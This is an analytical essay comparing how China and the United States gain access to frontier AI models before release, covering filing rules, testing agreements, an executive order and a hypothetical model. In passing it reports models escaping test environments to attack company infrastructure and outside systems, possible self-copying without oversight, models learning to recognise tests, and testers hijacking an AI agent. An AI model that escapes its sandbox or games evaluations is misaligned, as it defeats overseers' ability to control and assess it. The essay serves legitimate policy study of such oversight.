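1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points. The model's true rate on questions of this kind is therefore probably between 88 and 92 percent. A model that just reaches the pass mark may well be slightly below it. If the true rate were 89 percent, the model would still pass about one time in six, and a developer that drew four fresh samples without changing the model would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

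The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. If the developer has written easy questions, a larger sample will make the score more precise but will not correct for that. The score also does not mean that the model misbehaves in a tenth of ordinary conversations, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers.

More importantly for foreign governments, the result contains no information about the model's weights or dangerous capabilities. Two models with quite different internals could both score 90 percent, and one might have learned to recognise the test. A model that declines to write attack code passes whether or not it is able to write it, and the standard does not provide for the grey-box access that would show whether it can.

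### Cyberattacks and loss of control

China's standard-setters once considered such capabilities. In TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document on which they based the standard, they told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including a model's ability to deceive humans, copy or modify itself, write malware and help make biological or chemical weapons. They gave no tests for any of these. They dropped the passage from the draft national standard of May 2024, and none of the 31 risks in the final version is a dangerous capability. One of the 31 is "other content prohibited by laws", which might cover an answer containing malware. A question bank could then include a request for malware, but it would test only whether the model refuses.

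Less binding documents have been more ambitious. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including that they make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Carnegie found the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying. According to Hogue-Spears, the framework also lists loss of control as a risk and calls for circuit breakers under human authority, but it is voluntary. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarises as a commitment to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and evaluation. The article doesn't require any particular test, though it could be used to justify almost any test in the future.

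The industry ministry is more likely than the CAC to run technical testing. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen names data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as the concerns. Neither has much to do with whether a model can attack a power grid, though the benchmark is at an early stage and its scope could still grow.

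The ministry's research academy, CAICT, already tests models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine as medium risk, three as low and one as controllable. It has found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has studied loss of control in more depth. According to Digitimes, the laboratory warned, after research on models including DeepSeek's, that AI systems might copy their own code onto other machines without human oversight. China therefore has people who can test for frontier risks, but its published rules do not require a model to pass their tests before release.

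For now, the most detailed rules on frontier risks come from the companies. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (roughly, "DeepSeek releases AI risk policy, with stricter review before it opens its strongest models"). If DeepSeek intends to publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards of its online service, because the weights don't include them. These tests are closer to grey-box testing than anything in the national standard.

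In each of the four areas, DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three tiers. L1 means it is less capable than the strongest model with public weights, and DeepSeek may publish it after the ordinary safety assessment. L2 means it equals or beats that model but falls short of the best models that companies keep behind an interface. L3 means it has also caught up with those. An internal ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, must approve publishing the weights of an L2 or L3 model. An L3 model's remaining risk must also be sufficiently far below DeepSeek's red lines.

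These tiers measure a model against its competitors, not against a fixed level of danger. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly better at hacking than any with public weights, which makes it L2. If Moonshot AI publishes a better one the next month, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without having changed. This makes some sense, because criminals would already have Moonshot's model and DeepSeek's would add little, but if every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. Liu doubts whether the policy will hold for a different reason, which is that a company may not keep its own safety commitments when they conflict with its commercial interests. He mentions no government role in the approval.

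MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will offer them only to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. It had also combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences as a result. The filing procedure has no step that would have revealed any of this unless the company chose to mention it.

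Outsiders rarely see such results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, and for nine of those the results were available at or before launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all. Reuters reported the study in October, and China Economic Review (2026) summarises the figures in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*.

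The study therefore counted only published test results, not all risk assessments, and the companies may have run tests without publishing them. For public chatbots they almost certainly did, because the filing requires a self-assessment. The figures are better evidence of how little a foreign government can learn from public sources than of how little Beijing knows. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told Digitimes that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because a model seen as dangerous would struggle with regulators and investors. If she is right, the power to stop a release gives developers a reason to keep quiet about the risks regulators most want to know about.

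### Does China have a ready-made release gate?

Hogue-Spears argues that when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, Beijing will need to add only a few things to the filing rules it published in 2023. Developers would have to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, and they would face tighter controls when they retrained a model or connected it to new tools. The registration could also carry conditions on who may use the model. He writes that these changes would require new standards but no new legal theory.

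He is probably right on the legal point. Article 17 requires an assessment under "relevant state provisions", and the state can write more provisions. The CAC also has the leverage to ask for a version without safeguards. A procedure that companies already know, backed by penalties, is a large advantage.

But the filing requirement covers only some of the ways a model can do harm. If a Chinese developer had a model that could break into a power company's network, it would have to file before opening a public chatbot. Officials could hold the chatbot back, although their usual questions might not uncover the problem. The developer might also have to file if it sold access only to businesses, since industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some products for companies. If it published the weights on a foreign platform, it would not obviously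 be providing a service to the Chinese public. Officials could threaten its other business, but nobody could recall weights that people had already downloaded. The Interim Measures do not apply if the developer only uses the model internally.

Open weights are the most serious of these gaps because many of the strongest Chinese models are released with them. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top in coding. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote that it was released seemingly without close scrutiny, and that the Chinese government did not appear to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. The same month, according to Hogue-Spears, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The trade ministry's involvement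 suggests that the CAC's existing controls may not have been enough to restrict that access.

Scrutiny may also happen out of public view. Developers regularly talk to regulators informally, and the notes to a ChinaTalk podcast with Sheehan and the technology analyst Kevin Xu describe releasing a frontier model without advance notice as "very bold and self-destructive behavior". Informal contact can stop a release as effectively as a law, but it is much harder for a foreign government to verify, and it works only if the developer knows what its model can do and is willing to tell regulators.

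People who follow Chinese AI closely disagree about what Beijing would do with a model like Mythos. Three ChinaTalk contributors put the chance that it would allow a release with minimal intervention at 20, 35 and 45 percent. Two of them thought it most likely that ministries and trusted companies would get access first, and the third rated that no more likely than a release with minimal intervention. They would have less to disagree about if China already had a working pre-release check for dangerous capabilities.

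The filing also comes late, shortly before a product reaches the public, and a model can cause trouble well before then. An OpenAI model got into Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and M4 attacked MiniMax's infrastructure while the company was still testing it. To examine models at that stage, the CAC would need authority over the research that the Interim Measures deliberately excluded in 2023.

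## American testing by voluntary agreement

No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a model before releasing it. The US institute tests models because the leading companies have agreed to let it. In June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary scheme, for models that are unusually good at hacking, and the NSA decides which models qualify. Chinese officials, by contrast, can delay a chatbot's release until its developer cooperates.

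### The institute's agreements

The institute signed its first two agreements, memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company was to give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

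The Trump administration kept and renegotiated both of its predecessor's agreements, and in May 2026 the institute announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. NIST says only that the older agreements now reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so outsiders don't know which terms changed.

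By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some on unreleased advanced models. The total seems to include tests done after release, and one model can account for several evaluations, so it is hard to tell how many new models the institute tested early enough to influence them.

NIST adds that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This grey-box access lets the institute test what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. But "frequently" implies that developers sometimes don't provide it.

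The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Officials checking whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, could not use a company's website, because the correct answers and some of the questions are secret. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside one. Officials would not necessarily control the weights, since the company or a contractor could run the servers and keep control of the files. NIST's announcement does not mention weights.

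### What the testers actually received

Individual tests show the access more clearly than the agreements do. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the length of the testing only as a "limited period". The testers asked the model questions and had it carry out tasks with software tools, and scientific experts reviewed some of its work. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, helped the Americans with the hacking tests. Black-box access would have been enough for everything NIST's report describes.

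o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45 percent), while the best older model solved 14. No older model had solved three of the 18, all of them about cryptography. On the British institute's own set of 47 challenges, o1 did worse than the best older model at the easier "apprentice" level, solving 36 percent compared with 46 percent. With only 40 challenges in the public set, chance could move a score by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble using tools, so a better-tuned one might have scored higher. The institutes called their findings preliminary and thought that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. They gave OpenAI the results before it released the model on 5 December, but the company had no obligation to act on them.

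In July 2025 the US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI had given the testers early access, which helped them understand how the system was built. They later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. Both looked harmless at first because other defences prevented attackers from exploiting them. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

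According to the same post, OpenAI gave the British institute deeper access to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute received versions of the models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI lists nothing comparable for the American test, though that test had a different purpose and may not have required such access. OpenAI could evidently give this much access when it saw a reason to.

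Some of the best evidence on how long testing lasts comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The blogger miclchen collected the figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The US institute had one week to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of trying to break its safeguards. It had one week again for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, about four times as long, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

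A week is enough to run existing tests but much too short to design new ones for an unexpected ability. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. The institute's government staff have the same problem unless they see a model earlier in its development.

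### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, but he delayed signing after industry objected, and the final version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules on models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme.

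The first clause, 3(a), calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might reveal how the NSA breaks into computers. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. The institute could still test such a model under its own agreements.

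The same clause gives the decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and officials elsewhere in the War Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that the assessments be checked by government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from developers. This seems sensible, although it would take more time. The order does not mention the US institute, whose parent, NIST, has only a consulting role in setting up the scheme.

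Clause 3(b) deals with access. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The two sides can then choose those partners together. The aim is to give organisations such as power companies time to find and fix their weaknesses before criminals can use the model.

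The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, two months before the public launch. However, "up to" makes 30 days the maximum, so a company could allow only three days and still comply with the wording. The clause also doesn't cover a company's own use of a model, which may start months before any outsider sees it.

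Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks, which the government needs as well as the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers. It also expects officials to ask participating companies more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, which would give the government more than black-box access.

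Clause 3(c) prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so this order won't be the legal basis for stopping a release. Congress could still introduce licensing, and section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

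### The framework that the White House kept private

Officials completed the framework for this scheme by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House briefed a group of companies and told them it would not publish the text. The order did not require this, because it had classified the benchmark but not the framework.

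Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about that briefing. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
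- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is in charge of it.
- The government would rather see models that are close to release than early versions.

The second point is the most relevant to how deep the access goes. Storing a model in a secure environment may mean that the government keeps a copy of the weights, or only that the company runs the model on secure servers that officials can reach. It isn't clear from the reports which is true. The preference for nearly finished models makes the results more relevant to the product, since a developer can change a model a lot in its last months of training, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

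The exemption for open models is odd from a safety point of view, since a company can repair a closed model after release but cannot take back published weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption and notes that open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, which is a reasonable defence while it remains true. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the same briefing told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. For now, the American scheme has much the same gap as the Chinese filing procedure.

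Keeping the framework private may also reduce the number of companies that join. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). He had not done so by the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Companies deciding whether to volunteer can at least ask for a briefing, but foreign governments have to rely on leaks to learn what American officials can see.

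### What the Joint Commitment adds

On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which models hacked outside systems, Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the document "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution.

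The companies promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team would check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

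None of this gives the government a model or a document. The auditor works with the company, and the reports go to the company's board. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. The accord creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the companies already had several of the practices in place.

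The accord could still matter later. According to its text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress could then require companies to send the auditors' reports to officials. The accord also includes Meta, which was not one of the five companies whose testing agreements the institute had announced by May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and gave Trump the credit.

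### A small institute without a permanent director

The US institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. It has to use that money to test models from at least five companies for skill at hacking, biology and much else. The Congressional Research Service found that Executive Order 14409 provides no new money for the tasks it sets and relies on existing appropriations.

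The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was out after four days in the job in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the three new agreements in May and resigned within months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. This turnover probably hurts an institute that depends on the goodwill of companies more than it would hurt a regulator. A director who knows the company and will still be there for the next release is useful when a developer offers three days with a new model and the institute wants ten.

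In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The o1 report had given the number of challenges, the scores and the faults in the version supplied. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely mostly on system cards, which companies write about their own products. A company has no obvious reason to mention in its system card that the government asked for more time and didn't get it.

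Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the institute's findings will become political, or that officials will soften them to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Reporting to the White House could help the institute put pressure on reluctant companies, while also making its findings less convincing to anyone who suspected the White House of wanting a particular answer.

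The agreements have survived a change of president and two changes of the institute's name because successive officials and companies have wanted to keep them. The arrangement is therefore more durable than one would expect from the institute's staffing.

### What the law can compel

The federal government once required developers of the largest models to report to it. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Nearly all of these laws and bills would have developers give officials documents.

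| Measure | Status | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Documents: training plans, security measures for the weights, and results of the developer's safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in 2025 | Documents: the developer's safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | Documents: the developer's safety protocol, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
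| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Bill in Congress | Documents: evaluations that look mainly for discrimination and similar harms |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill of 2025 | The model: code, training data and weights, if the Energy Department asks for them |

Two other federal proposals are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service says that a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers security testing of frontier models, but does not specify whether officials would do the testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Her argument is about which officials should be in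 charge, and it would apply whether they received a model or a report about one.

The state laws cover the period before release, which the federal schemes miss. A developer that has to send California a summary of the risks from its internal use of models must think about those risks when the order's 30 days may not have begun. But the developer writes the summary itself, and SB 53 gives California no right to run the model and check it. The state laws may not last in their present form, since Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI. Lawmakers behind three such laws called the recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

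### Can a developer refuse?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On this view, no large developer could really decline to take part. Ropes & Gray argues more mildly that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the expected standard of care, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

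The government can hurt an AI company's business. It administers export controls and buys AI, and a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House intervenes case by case without clear rules. A company that cannot predict the next intervention has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, and refusing to let them test a model would strain that relationship.

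The opposite view is that the government's access lasts only as long as companies want it to. Neither the order nor the published accounts of the agreements include a penalty for leaving, and the industry's objections helped cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government experts found two serious security flaws for OpenAI, which could then fix them before criminals exploited them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that the institute should be stronger. A single federal tester would presumably also suit the company better than several states with different demands.

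Thierer is probably right about outright refusal, at least for the few companies that make the strongest closed models. It is much less clear that officials can insist on the details of access. A developer could stay in the scheme but offer five days instead of 30, a version with its safeguards still on, or black-box access when the testers had asked about the training data. It could still call itself a full partner, and officials could cite no rule against this. The one-week windows for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest that the arrangement worked roughly this way, although the institute may have been content with a week.

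An official who threatens a company's sales can get it to delay a release or withdraw a product, because everyone can tell whether it has complied. A thorough test is harder to get this way, because the company knows which version is the most capable and which internal results were worrying, while the testers may not know what to ask for. The institute will therefore usually see what a developer is willing to show it, which may be a great deal when the two get along.

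## What each government would learn about the same model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou and a company in San Francisco build the same model, Heron. It has 2.5 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and can break into a power company's network, though it normally refuses to. Both companies finish training it in January and let their staff use it from March. The American company gives it to a few banks and utilities on 1 June, and both companies open it to the public as a chatbot on 22 June, without publishing the weights. The rules are those in force in early December 2026.

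### January and March

In January neither government has a right to know that Heron exists, and officials will hear about it only if the company tells them. China's filing rules exempt research and internal use, so the Hangzhou company has nothing to file. The White House order lets the San Francisco company ask during development whether Heron will count as a covered frontier model, but doesn't require it to. Neither government's testing rules could keep the company's staff from using Heron in March.

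By March, employees are giving Heron long tasks on the company's own computers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of the US institute, describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". If Heron got out of a test and into a hospital's network, the San Francisco company might have to report this to California as a serious incident. California would also receive the company's summaries of the risks from internal use. How much officials learn from these documents will depend on how the state carries out its law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to have consequences around the world.

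Washington might know more than California, since the US institute has tested models before release and could already have Heron if the company offered it. Beijing has no comparable arrangement for March. It is preparing safety standards that would run from development through deployment, according to *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg and other reports by the news aggregator AiSeek. The reports give no timetable.

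In March, the US government may know something about Heron, but its testing schemes give it no power to stop the June release. The Chinese government probably knows less, but the company will need that government's acceptance before it can launch the chatbot.

### June

In April the Hangzhou company sends its paperwork to the provincial cyberspace office and sets up a test account. Officials ask Heron about Taiwan, the Party's history and the country's leaders. They dislike some of the answers, and the company retrains the model twice. One tester asks for code to shut down an electricity substation. Heron refuses, as it should, and the tester moves on. Beijing could stop the release, and might well do so over a bad answer about history, but the test has given it no reason to worry about hacking.

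In San Francisco the NSA decides that Heron is a covered frontier model. The government can get access on 2 May at the earliest, 30 days before the banks and utilities get the model. The company supplies a version without safeguards, as developers often do for the US institute. This version breaks into a simulated power company in seven of ten attempts. NIST says specialists from across government give feedback on such tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, so the result would probably reach several agencies.

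The difference between the two tests is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that officials initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has this skill. If a model with the skill refuses the tester's request 97 percent of the time, and so does a model without it, a refusal leaves the estimate at 10 percent. Now suppose that officials test a version without safeguards for a week, and that a week would reveal the skill in four out of five models that have it. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the skill falls to

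(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. Even an unsuccessful search has told them something. The chatbot's refusal told the officials in China nothing about its skill, however many times they asked.

Washington now knows that Heron is dangerous, but the order gives it no authority to delay the launch. It could instead use export controls, which the Commerce Department extended to advanced AI models in June 2026, while authorising their release to specific trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel both the department's claim of jurisdiction over a model and its view that giving someone access to one is an export. If that view holds, the department could stop most public launches, because a chatbot open to everyone has foreign users from its first day. However, Webster's *Will China Crack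 Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) describes the American effort to control access to Anthropic's Mythos as somewhat confused.

The table compares the two testing systems.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary, with no stated penalty for leaving |
| Models covered | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China | Models from at least five companies; under the order, those above a classified hacking threshold, reportedly closed models only |
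| Moment of access | Shortly before public launch, with contact afterwards | Before or after release, as the developer agrees; under the order, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Depth | Black-box, plus the developer's documents | Black-box or grey-box, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Subject tested | Mainly content, above all political content | Hacking, biology and other national security risks |
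| Power to block | Can hold back a public service | None under the testing schemes; export controls in some cases |
| Publication of results | Names of accepted services, without scores or refusals | Some detailed reports in the past; the institute had stopped by August 2026, and the order's benchmark is classified |

Because China compels companies to take part, its government covers many services, though it mostly learns what public services say. In the periods for which figures exist, the CAC accepted about 20 services a month, while the US institute completed about two evaluations a month. The institute examines models for abilities that could get people killed. A Chinese official could therefore name hundreds of chatbots that refuse to insult the Party, while an American official could say which of about a dozen models can write an attack on a power grid. Neither government would have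 much of the other's information in its own files.

### Four variants

*The company keeps Heron for its own use.* The Chinese filing never begins, because there is no public service. In the United States, the order's 30 days never begin either. The San Francisco company could still let the institute test the model, and it would still have to send California its summaries. Both governments know least in this variant, although a company might have good commercial reasons to choose it if it used Heron to speed up its own research.

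*The company sells Heron only abroad.* Again the Hangzhou company has nothing to file with the CAC, whose rules protect the public in mainland China. Bit Wise suggests some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home. However, a separate rule might apply. Since 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry has required companies to register before they export certain AI technologies (商务部, 2026). Until a revised export catalogue takes effect, they must register sales of the technology, licences to use it abroad and transfers of control to a foreign owner.

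Most foreign customers would not trigger the registration requirement. Access through an app, a website or an API falls outside the export rules, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). The company would not have to register anything if a Brazilian bank sent questions to Heron on servers in Hangzhou, but it would have to register if the bank licensed Heron to run on its own machines in São Paulo. On the form, the company states who the two parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and what the deal is worth, but no official tests the model.

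Under the draft catalogue, Heron would also be a restricted technology, because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. A model would also qualify if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Officials could then refuse the Brazilian licence, again without learning anything about Heron's hacking ability.

The US government has more power to block sales to foreigners than sales at home, because export controls apply to foreigners, while the CAC has more power over services for people in China. If each company sold Heron only to Brazilians through an API, Washington would have a better chance of stopping the sale than Beijing, the opposite of what one would expect from the first row of the table.

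*The company publishes Heron's weights.* This removes most of the difference between the two governments, because anyone with enough computers then has white-box access. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which a state can afford. American and British government testers have already examined recent Chinese models this way. They rated the models' hacking skills well behind those of the best American ones, and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Washington could therefore learn more about the dangers of a published Chinese model than the CAC would learn from a filing, though too late to stop the release.

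Before publication, Beijing has a routine procedure for blocking a chatbot but would have to improvise to block the model behind it. This distinction reconciles specialists' differing accounts of what Beijing could do. Bit Wise found that regulators do block chatbots. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says that Chinese regulators currently have no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who gets it. Webster thinks the government certainly could stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means".

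The draft export catalogue does not seem intended to change this. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a news report on the draft, says that models already published are exempt and that future open releases can receive automatic licences. Officials would presumably learn of a coming release from the application, but an automatic licence would give them little chance to stop it. In the United States, the private framework reportedly excludes open models, so the government would have to rely on the institute's agreements.

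*The developer refuses to cooperate.* In Hangzhou, a company that won't provide a test account can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public. It could more plausibly refuse to provide a version without safeguards, because no published rule clearly requires one. But if officials wanted that version, they could keep finding fault with the ordinary version, and the company would probably give in.

In San Francisco, the company can decline the test and launch anyway, unless the administration uses export controls or some other threat. If the company declines, the institute would see only what any customer sees. Something similar has happened in Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the British institute would not get to test either company's new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.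 Britain isn't the companies' home government and has less to threaten them with. Still, only a year earlier, OpenAI had given the same institute versions with guardrails removed.

### Force and depth

A government's access to a model has *force*, meaning what happens if the developer refuses, and *depth*, meaning how much the examiner sees if the developer agrees. More forceful access is not necessarily deeper, though people tend to assume it is, perhaps because a search warrant gets the police further into a house than a polite request does. A warrant covers only the rooms it names, and a helpful owner may show the police others.

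China's filing process is forceful but gives the government only shallow access to each model. This is largely because officials want to know what a chatbot will tell the public, and they can learn that by talking to it. The CAC also already struggled to keep up with its filings, so it could not have spent a week looking for dangerous skills in each model, let alone received and protected hundreds of sets of weights. To get deep access, it would probably have had to cover far fewer companies.

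Voluntary access is more than a formality. The institute has received models with their safeguards removed, which the published Chinese rules do not provide for. A willing developer can also point testers to the results that worried its own staff, which would be hard to compel by law. American officials completed the voluntary framework in August, so FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, was premature in writing in July that the regime "appeared to collapse" after Trump signed the order.

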